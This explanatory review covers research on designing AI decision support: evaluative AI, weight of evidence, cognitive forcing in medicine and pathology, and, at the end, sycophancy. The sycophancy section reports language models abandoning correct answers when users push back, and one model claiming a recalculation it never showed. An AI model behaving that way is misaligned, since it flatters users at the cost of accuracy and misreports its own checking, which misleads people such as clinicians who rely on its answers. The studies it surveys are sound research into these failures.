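In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that decision support systems should often not make recommendations at all. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes his complaint about "recommend and defend", his term for systems that give one answer and explain why it is right. A user who disagrees gets little help in criticising that answer or testing their own idea.

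Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, follows research showing that experts tend to narrow the possibilities quickly and then look for evidence for and against each one that remains. In his example, the display gives a clinician examining a skin lesion three plausible diagnoses, including melanoma, and lists the features that support and contradict each one. The clinician chooses which to explore and makes the diagnosis. Miller accepts that this takes more effort than reading a recommendation, so he proposes it for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to consider.

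Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working display with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e:

weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio used earlier to work out how far an AI flag should raise a doctor's estimate of disease. Its logarithm is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when the evidence goes against it. Taking the logarithm also turns multiplication into addition.

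Suppose irregular colouring appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm gives a weight of +2. An even border appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions, a ratio of 0.5 and a weight of −1. A lesion with both features has a total weight of +1, which doubles the odds of melanoma.

If 10% of the lesions a clinic examines are melanomas, evidence that doubles the odds of melanoma raises its probability to 18%. The display would show more evidence for melanoma than against it, although the lesion is still probably something else. Le and colleagues note that the hypothesis with the highest total is the most probable only if all hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. A clinician would therefore need to see how common each diagnosis is as well as the evidence. Adding the weights also assumes that the features are independent. If irregular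 colouring usually comes with irregular streaks, counting both exaggerates the case for melanoma.

Calculating such weights for a photograph requires software that can find the relevant features. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which the user uploads an image of a lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses. The tool marks each feature on the image, shows five training images with the same feature, and gives the feature's weight for or against the diagnosis. One version uses names that dermatologists know, such as "irregular streaks". Another finds features by itself and labels them only with numbers, so users have to work out what "Feature 3" might be. The paper tests how well the underlying models classify lesions, but not whether the display helps anyone make a diagnosis.

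### House prices and incomes

In their main experiment, Le and colleagues tested the display of weights by asking 302 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without a prediction. The model was wrong about six of the houses.

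| Display | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| Evidence only, prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

Participants who saw the evidence on all three prices had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups, and they took no longer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a participant assigned to their answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better.

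Still, someone who gave every answer a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show that the evidence was better than no help. The first two columns measure reliance only for people who saw a prediction. For the other groups, these columns show how often participants happened to choose the same price as the model, whose answer they never saw.

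Compared with the ordinary display, showing evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by 7. If these effects held at other error rates, the new display would produce more right answers only when the AI is wrong in more than about 24% of cases. This threshold assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the right price. Some will have chosen the other wrong price, so the true threshold is higher.

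In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence on all three prices used it more often than the other groups for 10 of the 12 houses, and they noticed when two prices had about equal support. But for one expensive house, where all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium. The evidence came from the same model that had made the mistake, so showing all of it made the wrong answer seem better supported.

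*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included the missing group without AI. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to click a button to see the evidence on each side.

| Group | Brier score |
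|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| No AI | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences were not significant, so evaluative AI may have come last by chance. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. The model scored only 0.178, and 44% of the people without AI did better than the model. Each person made four estimates, so individual scores depended heavily on luck.

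Kornowicz describes participants' engagement with the evidence as superficial. Most of the evaluative AI group (57 of 91 people) opened both sides for every individual, but they usually clicked the two buttons within a few seconds of each other. When they described how they had reached their estimates, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. The lists of evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking, the opposite of what Miller hoped for.

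### Clinicians who could check the video

Miller had experts in mind, and estimating a stranger's income is not the kind of decision he described. A case study by Sporsem and colleagues is a closer match. It examines an AI system that uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement. The researchers followed the system's developers for 18 months while three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried it on nine infants. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each estimate only after deciding on treatment.

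When the system gave a risk of 1% for a child who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers had expected requests for technical explanations. They had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying a ten-second clip. They therefore added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised the estimate.

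With another infant, the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. The system and the clinicians disagreed most seriously about the eighth infant, whose risk the system estimated at 76% and the clinicians considered low. One clinician first thought, "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

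Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as evaluative AI. This stretches the term, because the system produces a single estimate and doesn't set out evidence for and against it. But the graph led clinicians to evidence they could judge with their own skills, and a ten-second clip is much quicker to check than a whole video. In the eighth case, the graph also gave them a reason to doubt their own conclusion instead of the AI's. The study has no data on whether these second looks made decisions more accurate, and closer monitoring of a healthy child burdens the family.

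### An advocate for each diagnosis

*How to Explain in XAI?*, by Fregosi of the University of Milano-Bicocca, extends the courtroom comparison with a "judicial" protocol, which replaces the recommendation with two competing diagnoses and a persuasive case for each. Fregosi calls these explanations "perorative" because they are meant to argue for a side, and they need not be factual.

Two explanations written to be equally persuasive don't show the user which diagnosis is more probable, whereas weights of evidence can strongly favour one option. Even if the system's recommendation would have been right 80% of the time, users of this protocol never see it and have to rely on their own judgement. Fregosi herself expects a single recommendation to lead to greater accuracy, but the hope is that doctors who choose between two cases will be more confident in their decisions and feel more responsible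 for them.

In an exploratory study, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures on 18 X-rays. They gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw two coloured maps, one showing evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against, and could revise their diagnosis. Fregosi calls the preliminary findings on accuracy encouraging. But the study didn't include an ordinary recommendation for comparison, so it can't show that two opposed maps work better. Some revisions might also have come from looking at the X-ray a second time.

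A second study, *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, compares ordinary recommendations with arguments for two opposing diagnoses. Some participants see one system present both diagnoses, while others see two systems defend one each. Fregosi expects users to take a dispute between two systems more seriously than one system that contradicts itself. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025. All participants complete the cases with ordinary recommendations first, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference in the later cases.

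### Several treatments to consider, or some to avoid

Doctors who treat sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Either treatment can do harm. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether less directive advice helps doctors cope with an unreliable AI.

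Their system compares a patient with 100 similar cases from hospital records. It groups those cases by the treatment they received and calculates the share of patients in each group who died in hospital. The researchers turned these estimates into three kinds of advice:

- a recommended treatment, the one with the lowest estimated risk of death;
- options to consider, the two or three treatments with the lowest risks;
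- options to avoid, the one to three treatments with the highest risks.

The system's choices appeared better overall than those of the doctors when compared on the records of 6,928 earlier patients. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The researchers built the experiment from six complex cases because doctors might most want help with them and the AI was least reliable there.

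Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each chose treatment for four to six of these patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice and withheld it in one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis specialists had already rated all 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient without seeing the AI's advice. A decision counted as optimal if the specialists had rated it highest for that patient.

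| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The last column is simulated from the choices of physicians working without AI. Physicians given a single recommendation were significantly more likely to make optimal decisions than those given options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). In the originally planned analysis, which compared the specialists' full seven-point ratings, the same difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

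No kind of advice produced results significantly different from working without AI. A single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not settle whether it helped. Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians did much better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the AI. But unaided physicians already reached 47.1%, so about 15 points of that 24-point gap reflect how much better they were than the AI on these cases to begin with.

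### Following half of the advice

Physicians given a single recommendation often overrode only part of it. For example, if the system recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid but add one vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose the recommended plan or a neighbouring one.

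| Decision | Without AI | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Neighbouring plan, good recommendation | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Neighbouring plan, poor recommendation | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The recommendation made physicians more likely to choose the exact plan it named, and this effect was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. Physicians chose neighbouring plans less often when the recommendation was good and apparently more often when it was poor, although the increase was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

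Sivaraman and colleagues infer that unexpected advice led physicians to reconsider the patient and improve on the recommendation. The data also fit a simpler explanation, in which physicians moved part of the way towards any advice without recognising which advice was poor. When the recommendation was good, about half of the unaided choices were one step away from it, so a small move towards the advice would land on the recommended plan. When it was poor, unaided choices were usually further away, and a similar move would often end on a neighbouring plan.

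Whether such a compromise improves a decision depends on where the best treatment lies. The experiment had only six patients, and for those with poor recommendations the best treatment was often next to the recommended one. If it had been on the other side of the grid, moving towards the advice would have made decisions worse. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it is more useful for suggesting an explanation than for confirming one. The physicians' comments support that explanation a little. Seven of the 158 who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

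Earlier research had found partial overrides in sepsis care. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they used an AI system that recommended treatments. Some ignored its advice and others relied on it throughout. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, while a fourth "negotiated", following one part and changing or postponing another. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it.

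*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a later think-aloud study with 25 physicians, looked at eight kinds of information a system might offer, including unusual features of the case and the choices of other doctors. Different kinds had different effects, such as prompting physicians to consider alternatives or helping them resolve contradictions. An evaluation that records only whether someone followed a recommendation would miss these effects, and would also miss cases where a physician accepts the advice on fluid but changes the drug.

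### Why the opposing case helps some users and burdens others

The poor result for options to avoid is not evidence against showing users the case against a recommendation, because those physicians had no recommendation to doubt. They saw a short list of treatments with a high estimated risk of death, most of which physicians rarely chose unaided. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, the share who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Physicians can evidently rely too much on a warning, as they can on a recommendation. In their comments, 23 participants said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

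The hotel experiment had only two possible answers, so an argument that a review was not genuine was also an argument that it was fake. Ruling out two of 14 sepsis treatments still leaves 12, which hardly helps the physician decide. Listing options to consider did narrow the choice, but the options could conflict. One physician wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Similar estimates for very different treatments may accurately reflect the evidence, but a physician who has to act within minutes still needs a way to choose between them. The Norwegian clinicians could go back to the video, but a list of treatments with estimated risks gives physicians nothing comparable to check.

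The experiments also used AI systems that were wrong far more often than most hospitals or banks would accept. The AI was wrong about 40% of the hotel reviews and half of the houses, and always following the sepsis recommendation would have led to an optimal decision less than a third of the time. With such systems, almost anything that makes users more sceptical will prevent many errors. If a system were right 95% of the time, users would have to read an opposing case beside every recommendation, and that case would nearly always support a worse answer.

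It makes more sense to show the opposing case only when something about the patient or loan applicant gives reason for doubt. Natural disagreement between two models is one such signal, and nearly equal weights of evidence for two diagnoses are another. In the hotel data, showing the opposing case whenever a second model with ordinary training disagreed with the first would have interrupted the user on 9% of reviews, and the first model was wrong on about half of those. To catch errors that both models make, the user would still need other evidence, such as a replayed video or a further test.

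Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for sepsis. The system would show a single recommendation first, let physicians open further options, and mark the cases it identifies as complex. Their experiment did not test this display. Kornowicz's results suggest that some users would never open the further options, since 34 of the 91 people who could request evidence left at least some of it unopened.

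## Deciding first, pausing, and other changes to the order of work

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the case and the advice together. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray may look mainly for signs of pneumonia and miss a detail that would have raised doubt. Some designs keep the advice the same but change when the user sees it or what the user must do before accepting it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Doctors used it long before medical AI, through checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis and rules that make them exclude an alternative.

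Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice. They start from the theory that people mostly decide by quick rules of thumb, because careful reasoning takes effort. Someone who works with an AI system soon settles on a rule such as "it's usually right" and stops assessing each recommendation. A forcing design should interrupt this habit:

- Deciding first: the user records an answer before seeing the AI's. If the two differ, the user knows that at least one is wrong and still has their own reasons to compare with the advice.
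- Advice on request: the user has to click to see the recommendation. Someone who asks for advice probably has a question in mind, and unrequested advice that contradicts a first idea can provoke resistance.
- Imposed delay: the system holds the advice back for a fixed time, in which the user can form a hypothesis to check the advice against.
- Questions before acceptance: the user has to consider, for example, which findings don't fit the recommendation.

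Making users click, wait or decide first gives them no new evidence about the case, so these steps help only if users can find a reason for doubt in what is already on the screen.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 adults in the United States, recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. The researchers simulated the AI and made it propose replacing the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

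Each participant worked with two of the designs. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. In the other three, participants had to click for the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI was shown as processing the image. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

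| Display | Right, all meals | Right, AI wrong | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. But people without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best.

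Forcing also failed to improve accuracy over all meals, probably because it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on those was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Underreliance therefore rose from about 28% to 33%. Buçinca and colleagues don't report these underreliance figures, and rounding makes them rough. If forcing changed overreliance and underreliance by the same amounts at other error rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

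*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises the earlier findings as better decisions but worse usability. In the meal experiment, decisions improved only when the AI was wrong. The loss of usability was also modest. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task harder. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though neither difference was significant. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, which would happen under any design if trusting people follow advice more readily.

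### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", the degree to which a person enjoys mental effort, and split participants at the median.

| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: followed the AI | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the AI | 50% | 37% |
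| Low need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 9% | 26% |

The researchers conclude that forcing is more beneficial for people who enjoy thinking, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. People who enjoy thinking more and those who enjoy it less both became significantly better at removing the right ingredient, by similar amounts. The groups differed more on the complete answer, which also required the best replacement. The group that enjoys thinking more improved from 2% to 11%, while the other group's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. However, the researchers tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one of them doesn't establish that the gains differed.

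Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment to support the claim that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to rely too much on AI advice, but the table shows that people in the low group followed wrong advice less often. This was partly because they more often made other mistakes of their own.

Forcing lowered ratings only among people who enjoy thinking. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less motivated to think might therefore accept stricter designs.

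### Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI

Swapping ingredients requires no training, and a poor choice hurts nobody. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested deciding first on 19 veterinary radiologists doing their normal kind of work. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before clicking to reveal the output, and could then revise them.

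The AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. The share of radiologists reporting a finding jumped at 60%, by 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's output immediately and by 11 among those who judged first. If the triangle had no influence, that share should rise smoothly with the AI's confidence. But the second group hardly changed any answers after seeing the triangles, so most of their 11-point jump must reflect the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's influence than the full 24.

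This pull is an example of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In a later analysis, the researchers saw it mainly with non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%).

Fogliato and colleagues also measured performance separately for right and wrong advice on the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the correct answer is most certain.

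| Order of work | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI output shown with the X-ray | 4% | 38% |
| Own judgement first | 6% | 34% |

As expected, judging first reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, but the study had so few radiologists that the differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, judging first adds more errors than it prevents when the AI is accurate. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, and at that rate judging first would prevent about two cases of overreliance per 1,000 findings and add about 19 of underreliance. But the added errors were false alarms, and a clinic worried about missing disease might accept some of them.

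Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups took an average of just over three minutes per X-ray, and their median times differed by 13 seconds. Times varied so much between people that the true difference could plausibly be a minute in either direction.

### When the first answer becomes the anchor

The main objection to deciding first is that people will defend whatever they have written down, so their own answer can anchor them instead of the AI's. The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

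Most of these refusals were probably mistakes. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. With only two possible answers, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Answers were judged against the majority vote of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so whether some of these refusals were mistakes is debatable.

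But the order of work explains only a small part of the wrong rejections. By the same calculation, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start wrongly rejected it in favor of their own reading on about 6% of findings, compared with 7.5% for those who judged first.

Doctors can also change their minds after committing to an answer. The physicians in the citation experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first, yet they switched to the language model's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They gave up their own answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and the model was wrong. No group saw the model's answers from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what difference the order made.

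The physicians may have been more willing to switch because they were given a guideline passage to read and had to rate it before continuing. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a triangle, which gave them no new argument for reopening a finished report. This explanation is untested, and the experiments differ in many other ways. But it suggests that hospitals that make doctors decide first should also give them something to check when the AI disagrees.

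### Ten seconds to count tumour cells

Users need time to pause or take a second look. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how time pressure affects reliance on AI in pathology. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI that was accurate on about half of the images.

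Laboratories need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had earlier placed the sample on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI switched to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Rosbach and colleagues call the 38 new errors automation bias and give its rate as 7% of all assessments with AI. The rate would be higher as a share of the cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, because this kind of error was possible only in those cases.

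Such cases were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in each condition, but time pressure made the errors larger. The estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it, though each average comes from only a few cases.

The researchers then estimated how much weight the experts gave to each source:

final estimate = constant + a × own earlier estimate + b × AI estimate

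| Condition | Weight on own estimate (a) | Weight on AI (b) |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, the expert's final estimate would be about 28% without the countdown and 29% with it, leaving out the constant. Both are above the threshold. In a separate test, experts moved significantly further towards the AI's estimate with the countdown (p = 0.017). More experienced experts moved less.

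Giving advice about half the weight is often sensible, although Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight experts gave the AI's advice as anchoring. They cite research that recommends equal weighting when the advice is independent of one's own estimate. The experts' average error fell when they had the AI's advice, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The experts also gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may partly reflect skill in telling good advice from bad, but some of it would appear even if they had ignored the AI. Someone whose first estimate was far off will usually be closer to the truth on a second attempt, and so closer to an accurate AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so ordinary variation between two readings may also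 account for some of the 38 harmful switches.

The study did not include a forcing design, but Rosbach and colleagues recommend testing one under time pressure. A 30-second wait would not work when an expert has to finish the task in ten seconds. In a real laboratory, time pressure comes from the number of samples, so staff could pause over one image but would have less time for the others.

### A second system that asks questions

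Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose adding a separate program that questions the doctor about a planned decision. It would ask about the weakest evidence for that decision, the strongest evidence for an alternative, and any missing evidence that could change the answer, such as a test nobody has done. Some hospital software instead requires a reason only when a doctor overrides its advice, which makes accepting the advice easier.

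Haselager and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man with chronic back pain. A prediction tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. His pain spread to both legs after 500 metres of walking, eased with rest and was worse downhill. These symptoms fit spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, but a physiotherapist on the programme was the first to consider it. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms. Haselager and colleagues think a question from the software could have led the surgeon to the diagnosis sooner.

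The question would have drawn attention to a reason to doubt the prediction that was available from the start. But the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because 28 in 100 such patients should benefit from surgery and he may have been one of them. It is also unclear how the program would find the right question. Haselager and colleagues say that the prediction tool can't handle unusual cases for which it has little data. If the program chose its questions by a statistical analysis of the same data, it would have the same problem. The physiotherapist recognised the symptoms from medical knowledge that the tool lacked.

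The system in this example was hypothetical. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) has since classified the questions such a program might ask clinicians, drawing on the Socratic method. Two researchers from medicine and three from education commented on the classification. It is useful for designing a trial but doesn't show whether the questions would reduce either error.

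Evidence on forcing with language models is also thin. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* applies forcing to AI-assisted writing, where a suggestion is often neither right nor wrong. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a trial with four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed. Their main experiment showed its 47 participants only accurate suggestions, so it could not measure overreliance. The trial in Pakistan came closer to testing advice on request, since physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Those with access to flawed advice still scored well below those with access to error-free advice.

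### Forcing only on doubtful cases

Because forcing takes effort, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only where it is likely to improve the decision, as a lender might add a step only for uncertain loan applications. This could work in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, where the AI is wrong in 100 and a warning flag appears on 150. The flagged recommendations include 60 of the 100 errors, so forcing could be limited to those 150 and still cover most of the errors.

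Suppose forcing has the same effects as in the meal experiment, with 19 more right answers per 100 wrong recommendations and five fewer per 100 right ones. Making the user wait 30 seconds on every case would add 19 right answers, lose 45 and take more than eight hours. Making the user wait only on the flagged cases would add about 11, lose about five and take 75 minutes. The gain would be smaller if the flagged cases were also harder for the user. The 40 wrong recommendations without a flag would still reach the user with no pause.

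## Challenging an AI assistant in conversation

In a chat, a user who doubts a recommendation can type "Are you sure?", and the assistant will either defend its advice or withdraw it. Heat maps, scores and flags do not change in response to a user's doubts.

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for a drug dose and thinks the answer looks high. If the dose is right but the assistant apologises and halves it, the doctor may prescribe too little. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. If the assistant instead persuasively defends a wrong dose, the doctor may abandon a justified override. A doctor who accepts the halved dose has overridden the assistant's correct first answer and followed its incorrect revision, so evaluators have to specify whether they count the first answer or the last.

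### What a retraction is worth

An assistant's retraction is weaker evidence that its first answer was wrong if the assistant often retracts right answers too. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured this with small open models that answered four-option questions from two standard tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. After every answer, right or wrong, the model received the same challenge: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It could then write a reply of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving a final answer.

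| Model and test | First answer right | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Corrections as share of all switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 59% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 69% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. In 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B would get 660 right at first. After being challenged, it would abandon 90 of those right answers and correct 147 of its 340 wrong ones. So 147 of these 237 switches, or 62%, would be corrections. Of the other 763 answers, 193, or 25%, would be wrong. Some of those 193 were cases in which the model swapped one wrong answer for another, which Lee doesn't count separately. The model's first answer was therefore wrong at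 least 62% of the time when it switched and at most 25% of the time when it didn't, compared with 34% overall.

When an assistant retracts an answer, users have a reason to check, but not a reason to accept the new answer. With OLMo-2 on the ARC questions, more than half of the switches made the answer worse.

Lee also works out when it helps to challenge every answer. If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers dropped and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

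change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging an assistant increases its number of right answers only if a, the share it initially gets right, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it drops. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this limit is 76%. An assistant that was initially right 90% of the time and switched at the same rates would drop 122 right answers and correct 43 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. But a more accurate assistant may switch at different rates. On the ARC questions, which were easier for Qwen3-4B, it dropped far fewer right answers, and the limit rose to 93%.

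Real users don't challenge every answer. If they mostly challenge answers they have good reason to doubt, a larger share of the challenged answers will be wrong than if they challenged every answer, and so will a larger share of the retracted ones. But when an assistant retracts an answer only because the user objected, the retraction gives the user no more reason to doubt the answer than they already had.

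The length of the reply strongly affects how informative a retraction is. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12% of its wrong MMLU answers and dropped 8% of its right ones, so a retraction was weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. Polite concessions are also a poor guide to whether a model drops its answer. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its full MMLU replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet dropped only a fifth of its right answers.

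Some models do much worse. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model that dropped 22 to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models dropped 42 to 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected 12.5 to 14% of their wrong ones. These models may also have replaced many wrong answers with other wrong ones, so the figures don't show how often a retracted answer was right, but they do show that the new answer seldom was.

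### Whether the assistant checked its answer

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a similar test on larger commercial models. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and compared the result with a replay without it. The comparison matters because models sometimes change an answer when just asked again.

Researchers gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers. Under a mild challenge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed calculations. Under most kinds of polite pushback, 70 to 91% did, and about nine in ten of those ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, mostly changed its answers without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite view, it changed right answers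 more often than wrong ones. In one example, its reply mentioned a recalculation but showed none and gave a new wrong number.

So a user who gets a retraction should look for the work behind it. This is easiest in arithmetic, where anyone can repeat a step. But written work can also make a model less likely to give up a mistake. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with a full derivation containing one planted error, the model defended the wrong result against a challenge more often than when it saw only the result. Under two kinds of challenge, it still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned a sound one in only 6% and 4%.

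The wording of a challenge also matters, but its effect varies by model, so no single phrase safely tests every assistant. On moral questions with no agreed answer, a user who stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38 points, while a hedged challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 5. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively.

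### When the doctor proposes another diagnosis

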